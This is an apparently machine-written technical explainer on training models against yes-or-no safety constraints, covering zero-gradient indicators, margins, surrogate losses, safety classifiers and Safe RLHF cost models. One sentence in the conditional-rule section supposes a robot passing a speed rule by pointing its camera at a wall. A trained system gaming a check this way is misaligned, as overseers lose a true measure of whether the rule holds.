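# Training against yes-or-no safety rules: differentiable surrogate losses and the gradient signal from rare violations

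## Why a yes-or-no safety rule gives no gradient

Neural networks, including those that steer robots and write text, are usually trained using gradients. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function scores that behaviour, and the training program computes how fast the score would change if each parameter moved a little. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. Training then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

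Gradient-based training needs a loss that changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Safety requirements are often yes-or-no rules, such as whether a robot hits a wall or whether an answer helps someone build a weapon, and a small change in the parameters usually leaves the result the same. Practitioners therefore often train on a surrogate, a differentiable function that stands in for the rule. The surrogate never matches the rule exactly, and the mismatch matters more when violations occur once in a thousand tries or less.

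### The rule, the rate and the limit

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) describes a robot that must stay out of a forbidden zone. The robot's policy draws each action at random from a distribution that $\theta$ controls, and the robot's state moves step by step up to a final time. The run counts as safe only if the state is in the safe set at every step. The violation indicator is the function that returns 1 if a finished outcome, here a run, broke the rule and 0 if it did not.

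Safety rules for language models can also be yes-or-no. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix a prompt, let the model write its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and pass the answer to a judge that returns 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Once the opening of an answer counts as harmful, no continuation can make the answer harmless, which Nazeri and colleagues compare to a robot having hit an obstacle.

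Many such rules depend on a quantity that varies continuously. For the robot, it is the depth of its furthest intrusion into the zone, counted as negative if it stayed outside. This quantity is the margin, $g$, which is positive exactly when the outcome breaks the rule and near zero when the outcome almost breaks it. A run that ends just short of the zone is a near miss. The violation indicator is then $\mathbf{1}\{g>0\}$. A judge that returns only labels supplies no margin, so someone has to construct one. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) constructs one for fine-tuning a language model without weakening its refusals. The margin is the log-probability that a known safe answer has lost since fine-tuning began, minus the largest loss allowed.

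The violation rate, $p$, is the probability that an outcome breaks the rule. Since the indicator takes only the values 0 and 1, its expected value is the same number:

$$p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{g>0\}\big] = \Pr(g>0).$$

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing what is random. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so the only randomness is in how the model samples its tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 averages over harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 99.53% of the time on the claude.ai website and 94.67% of the time through the programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The violation rates were therefore 0.47% and 5.33%, an elevenfold difference with the same parameters. Every request in the test was harmful and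 Anthropic deliberately graded the answers conservatively, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

The requirement $p(\theta) \le \varepsilon$ is a chance constraint, where the limit $\varepsilon$ is the highest violation rate the designer will accept. Chen and colleagues express the constraint as a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the whole run stays safe, so their limit is $\delta$.

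An average is much easier to handle than a rate, but the reason to constrain the rate of violations is that a good average can hide bad cases. Entesari and Fazlyab prove this with a two-valued example. Suppose the worst tolerable degradation on any one safety prompt is 1, and the designer caps the average at 0.1. A model that degrades by 1.5 on 5% of the prompts and not at all on the others averages 0.075, so it meets the cap despite failing on one prompt in twenty. A limit on the rate is also easier to state than a penalty weight. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that a constraint has an absolute meaning. A demand for 80% recall in one country means the same thing whether the classifier faces one other requirement or a hundred, whereas the effect of each penalty weight depends on the others.

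### A flat rule with a sloping average

To train against a chance constraint, one would like to know how $p$ changes with $\theta$. The obvious plan is to collect a batch of outcomes, differentiate the indicator for each of them, and average. It fails at the differentiation. As a function of the margin, the indicator is 0 everywhere below zero and 1 everywhere above, with a jump between. Both stretches are flat. By the chain rule,

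$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbf{1}\{g(\theta)>0\} \;=\; 0 \times \frac{dg}{d\theta} \;=\; 0 \qquad \text{whenever } g \neq 0,$$

and at $g=0$ the derivative does not exist. The factor $dg/d\theta$ may hold just what the optimiser needs, namely which way to turn the wheel to get clear of the zone, and the zero in front wipes it out. A near miss and a run that never came close both contribute nothing. So does a collision. *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (2025) draws the general conclusion for classifiers: objectives and constraints built from this indicator have zero gradient almost everywhere, which puts gradient-based methods "out of the question".

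The problem is worse with a fixed dataset and a deterministic classifier, because the measured rate is then a step function of $\theta$. Cotter and colleagues give the example of requiring a classifier to label at least 80% of its $N$ training examples as positive. As $\theta$ changes, the share of positives stays constant until one example changes sides, then jumps by $1/N$. The derivative of that share is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so even computing it exactly gives no useful gradient.

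The true probability is another matter. Consider the language model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the violation rate adds these up over the harmful answers:

$$p(\theta) = \sum_{y} \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y \mid x)\,\mathcal{H}(y),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is the judge's verdict. The verdicts are fixed zeros and ones, and $\theta$ does not enter them. What $\theta$ moves is the probability of each answer, and it can do so smoothly. If an update cuts the probability of one harmful answer from 0.0010 to 0.0009 and hands the difference to a harmless one, $p$ falls by 0.0001, although no answer has changed its label.

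Sampling actions makes the violation rate change smoothly as the policy changes. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on safe updates to reinforcement-learning policies, gives two versions of one safety condition. The first is whether the policy's most likely action is safe, which is a yes-or-no quantity with no usable derivative. The second is the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions, which is differentiable. Suppose a policy puts 51% on a safe action and 49% on an unsafe one, and an update swaps the two figures. The violation rate rises from 0% to 100% if the policy always takes its most likely action, but only from 49% to 51% if it samples.

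Randomness does not guarantee that the rate $p$ changes smoothly, although it does in most systems that people train by sampling. If the noise takes only a few separate values, the rate is again a step function. *Inner Moreau envelope of nonsmooth conic chance constrained optimization problems* (2023) gives technical conditions under which a probability of this kind is continuously differentiable, and a formula for its gradient.

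The sum over answers has about as many terms as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length, which is too many to add up. In practice, people estimate the sum by sampling answers, and are then tempted to go back to the obvious plan.

### The example in numbers

One small example shows exactly what goes wrong, and it will serve for the later sections too. Let

$$g = \theta + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

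with a violation when $g>0$. Read $\theta$ as the point where the robot aims to stop, measured from the edge of the forbidden zone, with negative values outside it. Then $w$ is the robot's positioning error on a particular run, a standard normal variable. The robot enters the zone when $w > -\theta$, so

$$p(\theta) = \Phi(\theta), \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = \varphi(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\theta^2/2},$$

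where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ its density. At $\theta=-3.09$ the violation rate is about 0.001 and its derivative about 0.0034. That derivative is small in absolute terms, but compared with the rate it is large. Aim a tenth of a unit further back, at $-3.19$, and the rate drops to about 0.0007, a cut of more than a quarter.

The obvious way to estimate the gradient is to draw values of $w$, differentiate the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\theta+w>0\}$ with respect to $\theta$ for each draw, and average the results. For a fixed $w$, the derivative is zero except at the single point $\theta=-w$, where the indicator jumps. The chance of drawing a $w$ that puts this jump exactly at $-3.09$ is zero, so every draw gives a derivative of exactly 0, and so does the average over any number of draws. But the true derivative of the probability that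 $\theta+w>0$ is 0.0034 at $\theta=-3.09$.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) present this step-function example in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* and credit it to their own earlier work and to Bangaru and colleagues. Their version allows normal noise of any variance. The numbers above come from setting the variance to 1 and picking a starting point.

It helps to see where the missing 0.0034 went. Use the same million draws of $w$ at both aiming points. About 1,001 of them are violations at $-3.09$ and about 711 at $-3.19$, so some 290 draws switched from violation to safe. The whole change in the rate consists of such switches. For a small move $h$,

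$$p(\theta+h)-p(\theta) = \Pr(-\theta-h < w \le -\theta) \approx \varphi(\theta)\,h,$$

which is the density of outcomes sitting right at the boundary, times the distance moved. A derivative taken draw by draw asks what happens under an infinitesimal move, and under an infinitesimal move no draw in the batch switches. Even for a move of one ten-millionth, the chance that any of the million draws switches is only about 1 in 3,000.

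The plan swaps the order of differentiating and averaging, but the jump makes this swap invalid. Physicists sometimes make it work by defining the derivative of a step as a Dirac delta, an infinitely thin spike with area 1. Integrating over the spike gives the right answer, but as Suh and colleagues note, this doesn't help a program that averages samples, because no sample ever lands on the spike.

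### Wrong without any scatter

An estimate can go wrong through bias or variance. Suppose many engineers each run the same estimation procedure with their own random draws. The bias is the gap between the true value and the average of their answers as the number of engineers grows without limit. The variance is the mean squared distance of the answers from that average. Larger batches usually reduce the variance but don't necessarily reduce the bias.

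Differentiating the indicator draw by draw gives 0 every time, so all hundred engineers report 0. The estimate has zero variance, but its bias is $-0.0034$, the full size of the true derivative. The usual check on a noisy gradient is whether it settles down as the batch grows. This error passes that check because the estimate is 0 at every batch size.

Suppose stopping closer to the zone saves the robot time, so the task loss pushes $\theta$ upward. The violation rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01 at $\theta=-2.33$ and reaches one half at $\theta=0$, but the computed gradient of the safety term stays zero throughout. Increasing the safety term's weight doesn't help, because it only multiplies a gradient of zero.

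Relative variance, the last of the three, is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, explain why plain variance misleads for rare events: it can shrink merely because the signal is shrinking. Counting violations shows this well. The share of violations among $N$ independent draws is an unbiased estimate of $p$, with

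$$\text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}, \qquad \text{relative variance} = \frac{1-p}{pN} \approx \frac{1}{pN} \text{ for small } p.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $p=0.5$, the variance is 0.00025 and the relative variance is 0.001, so the typical error is about 3% of the rate. At $p=0.001$, the variance is 250 times smaller, but the relative variance is about 1, so the typical error is as large as the rate itself. Relative variance measures only scatter, so the derivative of the indicator has the best possible value, zero, even though it is useless.

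### Three escapes

One solution is to replace the indicator in the loss with a smooth surrogate. Entesari and Fazlyab use a function that is never less than the indicator, so keeping its average under the limit also keeps the violation rate on the same examples under the limit. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses a smoothed step function. Under mild assumptions, the gradient of this function approaches the true gradient as the step narrows.

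Another option is to keep the indicator and change the gradient estimator. Chen and colleagues differentiate the log-probability of the actions the robot took, which is smooth, and use the safe-or-unsafe verdict only as a weight, so they never differentiate the indicator.

One can also constrain a different quantity. Tangri and Calliess bound the violation rate using the mean and variance of the cost that a run accumulates, and both depend on every run with a non-zero cost, whether or not it broke the rule. In the running example, the mean margin is $\theta$, so its derivative is 1 at every aiming point, but it determines the violation rate only if the spread of $w$ is also known.

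## Scoring how close an outcome is to a violation

A surrogate takes the margin as its input, so it can't contain information that the margin lacks. Write the surrogate as $s(g)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,s(g(\theta)) = s'(g)\,\frac{dg}{d\theta}.$$

Choosing a better $s$ changes only the first factor. If the margin does not change with the parameters, the second factor is zero, and so is the gradient for any surrogate. Two outcomes with the same margin also get the same loss, even if one nearly violated the rule and the other was far from violating it.

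Language-model training usually uses an answer's score as a weight on that answer's log-probability, much as Chen and colleagues use the safe-or-unsafe verdict on a robot's run. The margin therefore needs to differ between answers to the same prompt, because equal scores provide no basis for favoring one answer over another.

### Distances and speeds

Physical rules come with a margin almost for free. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, label simulated runs by two such rules. A car breaks the first when it comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and a robot arm breaks the second when its tip enters a sphere with centre $h$ and radius $r$. The matching margins are

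$$g_{\text{car}} = 0.2 - d, \qquad g_{\text{arm}} = r - \lVert q-h\rVert,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest vehicle and $q$ the position of the tip. Moving the tip a centimetre straight away from the centre lowers the margin by a centimetre, wherever the tip is. So the margin has a slope everywhere except at the exact centre, where the direction is undefined. A speed limit works the same way, with speed minus the limit as the margin.

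A score can easily lose this slope by accident. If a simulator reports only how deep two objects overlap, every near miss scores zero. The problem is less obvious with counts. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses benchmark tasks in which each step adds 0 or 1 to a run's total, and the run breaks the rule if the total exceeds 25. The total distinguishes a run that scored 24 from one that scored 2, but it is a sum of step functions, so its derivative with respect to the robot's actions is zero almost everywhere, like that of the violation indicator.

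A distance can also be the wrong thing to measure. Low and colleagues give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to get round a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road, even if the car deviates by the same amount and spends the same time off-lane. Distance to the next car similarly ignores how fast the two cars are closing.

### Rules built from "and" and "or"

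Many rules have several parts. Let $g_i$ be positive when part $i$ is broken. If all the parts must hold, one broken part breaks the rule, so the margin is the maximum of the $g_i$. If any one part is enough, the rule breaks only when every part does, so the margin is the minimum. Some papers score satisfaction instead of violation, which reverses the signs, so "and" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum. A rule that must hold at each of 1,000 steps is an "and" with 1,000 parts, so its violation margin is the maximum over all the steps.

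A plain maximum passes all of its slope to the single worst part. A smooth maximum shares the slope out:

$$\operatorname{smax}_k(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{k g_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \operatorname{smax}_k}{\partial g_i} = \frac{e^{k g_i}}{\sum_j e^{k g_j}}.$$

The smooth maximum overestimates the true maximum by up to $(\log n)/k$. For a run of 1,000 steps with a constant margin of −0.5 and $k=10$, it is $-0.5+0.69=0.19$, which is positive even though the run never broke the rule. Raising $k$ to 100 reduces the error to at most 0.07 but concentrates more of the gradient on the worst step. The smooth minimum, $-\operatorname{smax}_k(-g_1,\dots,-g_n)$, underestimates the true minimum, so it can score a broken rule as kept.

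Conditional rules bring a different problem. Suppose a robot must move slower than 0.5 metres per second whenever a person is within 2 metres. It breaks the rule only if the person is near and the robot is fast, so

$$g = \min(2-d,\; v-0.5).$$

At 3 metres per second with the nearest person 5 metres away, the margin is −3, a comfortable pass. The robot satisfies the rule trivially because the rule's condition was never met, and a training set without people would produce no violations. If $d$ comes from a camera that the robot steers, pointing the camera at the wall also counts as compliance.

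If the person is 1.9 metres away, the two parts are 0.1 and 2.5, so the plain minimum puts the whole gradient on distance. Even the smooth version with $k=10$ gives speed a share of only about 4 in 100 billion. The robot learns to keep another 10 centimetres away but practically nothing about braking. This happens partly because the formula compares metres with metres per second, and dividing each part by its typical spread helps. Counting how often the condition held shows whether the data tested the rule at all.

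### The output of a safety classifier

When a judge returns only labels, a classifier trained to imitate it can supply the margin, because it computes a number before it assigns a label. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) built one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* by fine-tuning the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open language model, on 2,500 prompt-answer pairs with human safety labels. Their classifier computes a raw score, the logit, which a sigmoid converts to a harm score between 0 and 1.

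The harm score makes a poor margin because the sigmoid compresses differences between large logits. Halving an answer's logit from 10 to 5 is a large improvement in the logit, but it lowers the harm score only from 0.99995 to 0.993. The sigmoid's slope at harm score $c$ is $c(1-c)$, which is 0.25 at $c=0.5$ but only 0.001 at $c=0.999$. Using the logit minus a chosen cut-off as the margin avoids this saturation.

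The logit doesn't necessarily rank near misses well, because a yes-or-no label records only which side of the line an answer is on, not how far it is from the line. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried using a safety classifier's logits as the harm score when training a language model. Harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, improved much less than it did with a score learned partly from comparisons. Pandit and colleagues report the opposite result, with human raters favouring the model trained on their classifier. But they also changed the method of enforcing the limit, and they leave separating the two effects to future work. The *Safe RLHF* comparison is therefore cleaner evidence, though it is only one experiment.

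### A cost learned from comparisons

The comparison-based score comes from a network called the cost model. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for two kinds of judgement. The workers labelled each answer, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt by harmfulness. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss for training the cost $C$ is

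$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term fits the rankings. A cost difference of 1 amounts to a predicted 73% chance that a person finds the first answer more harmful. Since some pairs consist of two safe answers, the rankings carry information about near misses that the labels don't. And the cost has no ceiling, so it can't saturate the way a harm score does.

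But the first term depends only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost leaves it unchanged. Rankings alone therefore don't give the scale the fixed zero that a margin needs. The other two terms provide it, because they are equivalent to comparing each answer with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary, which has a cost of 0.

In the first of three rounds, the cost model ordered 74.47% of the test pairs as the workers had and put 95.62% of the answers on the correct side of zero. For a cost model trained on data from all three rounds, the figures were 70.44% and 85.83%. The workers' agreement rate on safety was 66.53%, so some of the error is probably noise in the rankings. The scores were still accurate enough to be useful. After three rounds of training, with a multiplier that rose whenever the average cost was too high, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation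 prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The same scores may not be enough to reduce that share to one in a thousand, because the remaining violations are likely to be the ones the cost model scores wrongly, and further training against those scores would not remove them.

Later work has been less careful about where zero lies on the cost scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) drops the label terms and trains on comparisons alone. It still treats a cost above zero as harmful, although its loss doesn't fix the zero point. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also train on comparisons, but they compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model, so shifting the whole scale doesn't affect the result. The reference averaged about 0, so they set the threshold for their baseline at −10. They also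 use the same cost model to report percentages of "safe" answers, which a shift can change because they depend on an absolute cut-off.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the label terms can't keep zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, but their worked example counts each label only once per answer. The loss as Dai and colleagues write it repeats the label terms in every pair. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons, and with only five labels, an answer that people labelled safe is pushed up to a cost of about 0.1, on the unsafe side. When the label terms recur in every pair, they grow in number as fast as the comparisons. The same answer then settles at −0.45, still safe, if the safer answer is held at −0.9.

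Pandit and colleagues ran their classifier and the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers from their own model. The classifier passed 898 as safe, and human experts agreed about 842 of them. The cost model passed 230, and the experts agreed about 217. Both scorers were right about 94% of the time when they passed an answer, but the cost model recognised at most 26% of the safe answers. On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words, Safe RLHF's answers scored 0.07 under the cost model, 0.91 under the classifier and 0.89 under human judgement.

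They attribute this to keywords. One answer told a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, and the cost model scored it 0.80, well into the unsafe range. Keywords may be the cause, but a misplaced zero could produce the same counts. If every cost were one unit too high, most safe answers would score above zero even though the answers were still ranked correctly. Moving the cut-off would fix that, whereas a scorer that reacts to keywords needs new training data.

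### One label for a whole run

Sometimes the label covers an entire run, with no indication of which step went wrong. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, start from the natural model. Each step has a probability $p_t$ of being safe, and the run is safe only if all its steps are, so

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t .$$

A run labelled unsafe contributes $-\log(1-P)$ to the loss, where $P$ is the product of the $p_t$ over all steps. The derivative of this term with respect to $\log p_t$ is $P/(1-P)$. If the untrained network starts with $p_t=0.99$ at every step, then over 10 steps $P$ is 0.90 and the derivative is 9.5. Over 1,000 steps, $P$ is 0.00004 and the derivative is about 200,000 times smaller. The small probabilities of a violation at each step add up, so the network already predicts with near certainty that the run contains one, and an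 unsafe label produces almost no gradient. If $p_t$ starts at 0.9 instead, $P$ over 1,000 steps is about $10^{-46}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This makes the loss on a safe run infinite, unless the program adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

Chirra and colleagues replaced $1-\prod p_t$ with $\prod(1-p_t)$, which amounts to labelling every step of an unsafe run as unsafe. The long product then splits into separate terms, and the task becomes ordinary classification of steps with noisy labels. With enough data, the estimate for a step is the share of its appearances that fall in safe runs, and the step gets a cost of 1 if that share is below one half. Harmless steps that mostly appear in unsafe runs therefore get a cost too. Given feedback on every state, the learned cost never understates the true one, so the error is on the cautious side, but it is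 guaranteed to disappear only when people label single steps. In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, some of them with step-by-step labels, the method reached about 80% of the reward of a standard algorithm that knew the true cost. The final cost is still 0 or 1, so it loses the gradation in the estimate.

TraCeS keeps the product but changes its factors. A small recurrent network reads the run step by step, keeps a summary of past steps, and outputs the factor by which each step shrinks the probability that the run is still safe. If that probability drops from 0.95 to 0.19, the factor is 0.2 and the step's cost is $-\log 0.2 = 1.6$. Low and colleagues add up the logarithms and clip each one at −7 so that no single step can dominate the sum. To demand that 90% of runs be acceptable, they require the average total cost to stay below $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$. This requirement is stricter than the 90% target.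 If violating runs each have a cost of 7 and the others have none, only 1.5% of runs may violate.

In tests on 12 simulated robot tasks, the simulator supplied the labels every 5 or 20 steps, though people or monitors could in principle have done so. The method's average true cost ended below the hidden threshold of 25 in all 12 tasks. A standard algorithm with access to the true cost exceeded the threshold in five, though it often earned more reward, such as 3,008 against 2,373 in HalfCheetah, a running task. Low and colleagues report average costs for these tests but not the share of runs above 25, which could be large in one task where the average was 24.1. The method needed about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task.

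Sparser or less accurate labels hurt performance more in some tasks than in others. With 5,000 labelled runs and a single label at the end of each, the average cost stayed low in two of four tasks but reached 50.8 in HalfCheetah. With 20% of the labels flipped, it reached 49.0 in Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 17.2 in Ant, a four-legged one. In a small trial with a human labeller and 100 labelled runs per seed, 66.7% of test runs (20 of 30) avoided a fall, compared with 50.0% (15 of 30) for the method of Chirra and colleagues.

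Redistribution-based cost inference uses addition instead of multiplication, and works from a fixed dataset in which a monitor stopped each unsafe run at its first violation. Gelo and colleagues train a recurrent network to predict, from the steps so far, whether a run's total cost will be 0 or 1. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the run's actual total. If the predictions for a four-step unsafe run are 0.02, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90, the costs are 0.02, 0.03, 0.55 and 0.40, with the last including a correction of 0.10. Because every run's total is unchanged, a limit on the average undiscounted total permits the same policies as before, even if the network predicts poorly.

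Because the redistributed costs sum exactly to the cost of the whole run, a near miss totals zero. When a car comes close to another and then pulls away, its predicted cost rises and falls again, so the positive costs of the approach are cancelled by negative costs during the retreat. The redistributed cost is therefore no better than the violation indicator at measuring how close a whole run came to a violation, but it is more informative about individual steps. In the driving task, costs taken directly from the stop labels were near zero even in states dangerously close to other cars, while redistributed costs rose gradually during the approach.

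With 5,000 recorded episodes per task, Gelo and colleagues report that violation rates fell roughly fivefold in driving and in the robot-arm task. Driving reward was not significantly lower than without any safety constraint ($p=0.35$), but five seeds make this a weak test. The network learns which situations tend to precede a violation, not necessarily which actions cause it.

### Testing the margin on near misses

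Before training against a margin, it helps to check whether it ranks near misses above clearly safe cases on held-out data. The near misses have to be identified by a measure other than the margin. In a simulator, this can be the true distance to a violation. For text, it can be human judgments, with near misses being answers that people labelled safe but ranked as more harmful than other safe answers.

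One way to test a margin is to pair each near miss with each clearly safe case and compute the share of pairs in which the near miss has the higher margin, counting ties as half. A perfect margin scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The violation indicator scores exactly 0.5 because it gives both cases in every pair the same value. With 100 cases of each kind and a true value of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.03. The ranking accuracy of 70% to 76% for the Safe RLHF cost models doesn't measure the same thing, since it also includes pairs of a harmful and a harmless answer, which are presumably easier to rank.

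For text, the clearly safe cases should contain as many alarming words as the near misses, or a scorer that only detects keywords will pass. Adding a constant to the margin doesn't change the test result, so the zero point should be checked separately by measuring the share of safe cases above it and the share of violations below it. Both results can become outdated as training moves the model towards outcomes that are new to the scorer, which is why Low and colleagues keep labelling new runs and retraining their estimator while the policy learns.

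## Choosing a surrogate function and knowing its bias

After defining a margin $g$, we still have to choose the function $s$ that turns it into a loss. Training then lowers the average of $s(g)$ instead of the violation rate $p$, and the difference between them, $\mathbb{E}[s(g)]-p$, is the surrogate's bias. In the running example, the robot enters the zone once in a thousand runs ($p = 0.001$), but a plain sigmoid averages 0.064, nearly all of it from runs that stayed outside.

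### The usual shapes

Most surrogates in use are variations on a few curves. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, work with a hinge, a logistic and an exponential loss. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, discuss the linear function, the sigmoid and a smoothed step of their own, among others. The smoothed step uses a rounded version of $\max(x,0)$,

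$$r(x)=\tfrac12\left(x+\sqrt{x^2+\mu}\right),\qquad r'(x)=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+\mu}}\right),$$

where a small $\mu$ gives a sharp corner. As before, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.

| Surrogate | $s(g)$ | Slope $s'(g)$ | Never below the indicator | Convex | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $g$ | $1$ | no | yes | no |
| Hinge | $\max(g,0)$ | 0 below $g=0$, 1 above | no | yes | no |
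| Shifted hinge | $\max(1+g,0)$ | 0 below $g=-1$, 1 above | yes | yes | no |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^g)$ | $\sigma(g)/\ln 2$ | yes | yes | no |
| Exponential | $e^g$ | $e^g$ | yes | yes | no |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(g)$ | $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$ | no | no | yes |
| Smoothed step | $1-r(1-r(g+\tfrac12))$ | $r'(1-r(g+\tfrac12))\,r'(g+\tfrac12)$ | no | no | yes |

The next table gives each loss at five margins, with its slope in parentheses. The smoothed step has $\mu=0.01$.

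| Surrogate | $g=-3$ | $g=-1$ | $g=0$ | $g=1$ | $g=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation indicator | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (jump) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Linear | −3 (1) | −1 (1) | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Hinge | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (kink) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Shifted hinge | 0 (0) | 0 (kink) | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Logistic | 0.070 (0.068) | 0.452 (0.388) | 1 (0.721) | 1.895 (1.055) | 4.398 (1.374) |
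| Exponential | 0.050 (0.050) | 0.368 (0.368) | 1 (1) | 2.718 (2.718) | 20.09 (20.09) |
| Sigmoid | 0.047 (0.045) | 0.269 (0.197) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.731 (0.197) | 0.953 (0.045) |
| Smoothed step | −0.0015 (0.0004) | 0.002 (0.010) | 0.500 (0.980) | 0.995 (0.010) | 0.999 (0.0004) |

The curves differ most on deep violations. At a margin of 10, the exponential has a slope of about 22,000, so one bad case can dominate an update. The hinges and the logistic keep a steady slope. The sigmoid's slope is 0.00005, so training does almost nothing about the worst violations. The smoothed step's slope is even smaller at that margin, at 0.00003, but it shrinks with the square of the distance instead of exponentially. At a margin of 20, it is still tiny but about 3,000 times the sigmoid's.

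On the safe side, the plain hinge is flat up to the boundary, so near misses produce no gradient. The shifted hinge starts to rise at $-1$. The linear function rewards safe cases for becoming safer, however safe they already are.

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. When the margin is linear in the parameters, the average of a convex surrogate has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. This advantage mostly disappears for neural networks, whose margins are not linear in their parameters. The drawback of a convex surrogate is that it can't level off at 1 as the indicator does, because a convex curve that starts rising must keep rising at least as steeply.

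### Counting violations or adding up their size

Take two models and 1,000 test cases. Model A breaks the rule once, with a margin of 10. Model B breaks it ten times, each time with a margin of 0.1. All the other cases have a margin of −10. The violation rates are 0.001 for A and 0.010 for B. The mean hinge is

$$\frac{1\times 10}{1000}=0.010 \quad\text{for A},\qquad \frac{10\times 0.1}{1000}=0.001\quad\text{for B},$$

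so minimising the hinge selects the model that violates ten times as often. The exponential exaggerates the same mistake, with an average of 22 for A and 0.011 for B. The shifted hinge gives both models 0.011. The sigmoid gets the order right, at 0.001 and 0.005, but it halves B's rate because B's violations are so close to the boundary.

The linear surrogate has a different fault. It lets training offset violations by making safe cases safer than they need to be. For example, moving A's 999 safe cases from −10 to −10.01 lowers the total by 9.99, almost as much as moving its one violation back to the boundary.

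There are still good reasons to measure the size of violations. Ten one-millimetre intrusions may do less damage than one crossing at full speed, so a designer who cares about damage should prefer the hinge's ranking. Size is also less sensitive to a misplaced zero, which was a concern with the learned cost models. If the boundary in the example moved by 0.11, all ten of B's violations would disappear and its violation rate would fall from 0.010 to 0, but its mean hinge would change by only 0.001. An unbounded surrogate also still has a slope where a violation is deep, so training can correct it.

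These arguments hold only if the margin has meaningful units, such as depth in centimetres. A classifier's logit may not, because an answer with a logit of 10 isn't necessarily ten times as harmful as one with a logit of 1.

### What calibration promises

Classification theory has a standard test of whether a surrogate leads to the right decisions. Suppose a classifier gives each case a score $f$ and predicts the label $+1$ or $-1$ from its sign. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so it is a violation indicator with margin $g=-yf$, where $y$ is the true label. If the label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$, the expected surrogate loss for that case is

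$$\eta\,s(-f)+(1-\eta)\,s(f).$$

The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, whenever $\eta\neq\tfrac12$, every score with the wrong sign keeps this quantity strictly above its lowest possible value. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formal definition. Minimising a calibrated surrogate over all possible classifiers also minimises the 0-1 loss.

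*Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) gives a quick check for convex surrogates: the function must be differentiable at zero and slope the right way there (upward, when a positive margin means an error). The shifted hinge passes. With $\eta=0.7$, its expected loss is $1-0.4f$ for scores between −1 and 1, which is lowest at $f=1$, on the correct side. The plain hinge fails because it has a kink at zero, and a classifier that outputs 0 for every case reaches the minimum loss of zero without classifying anything.

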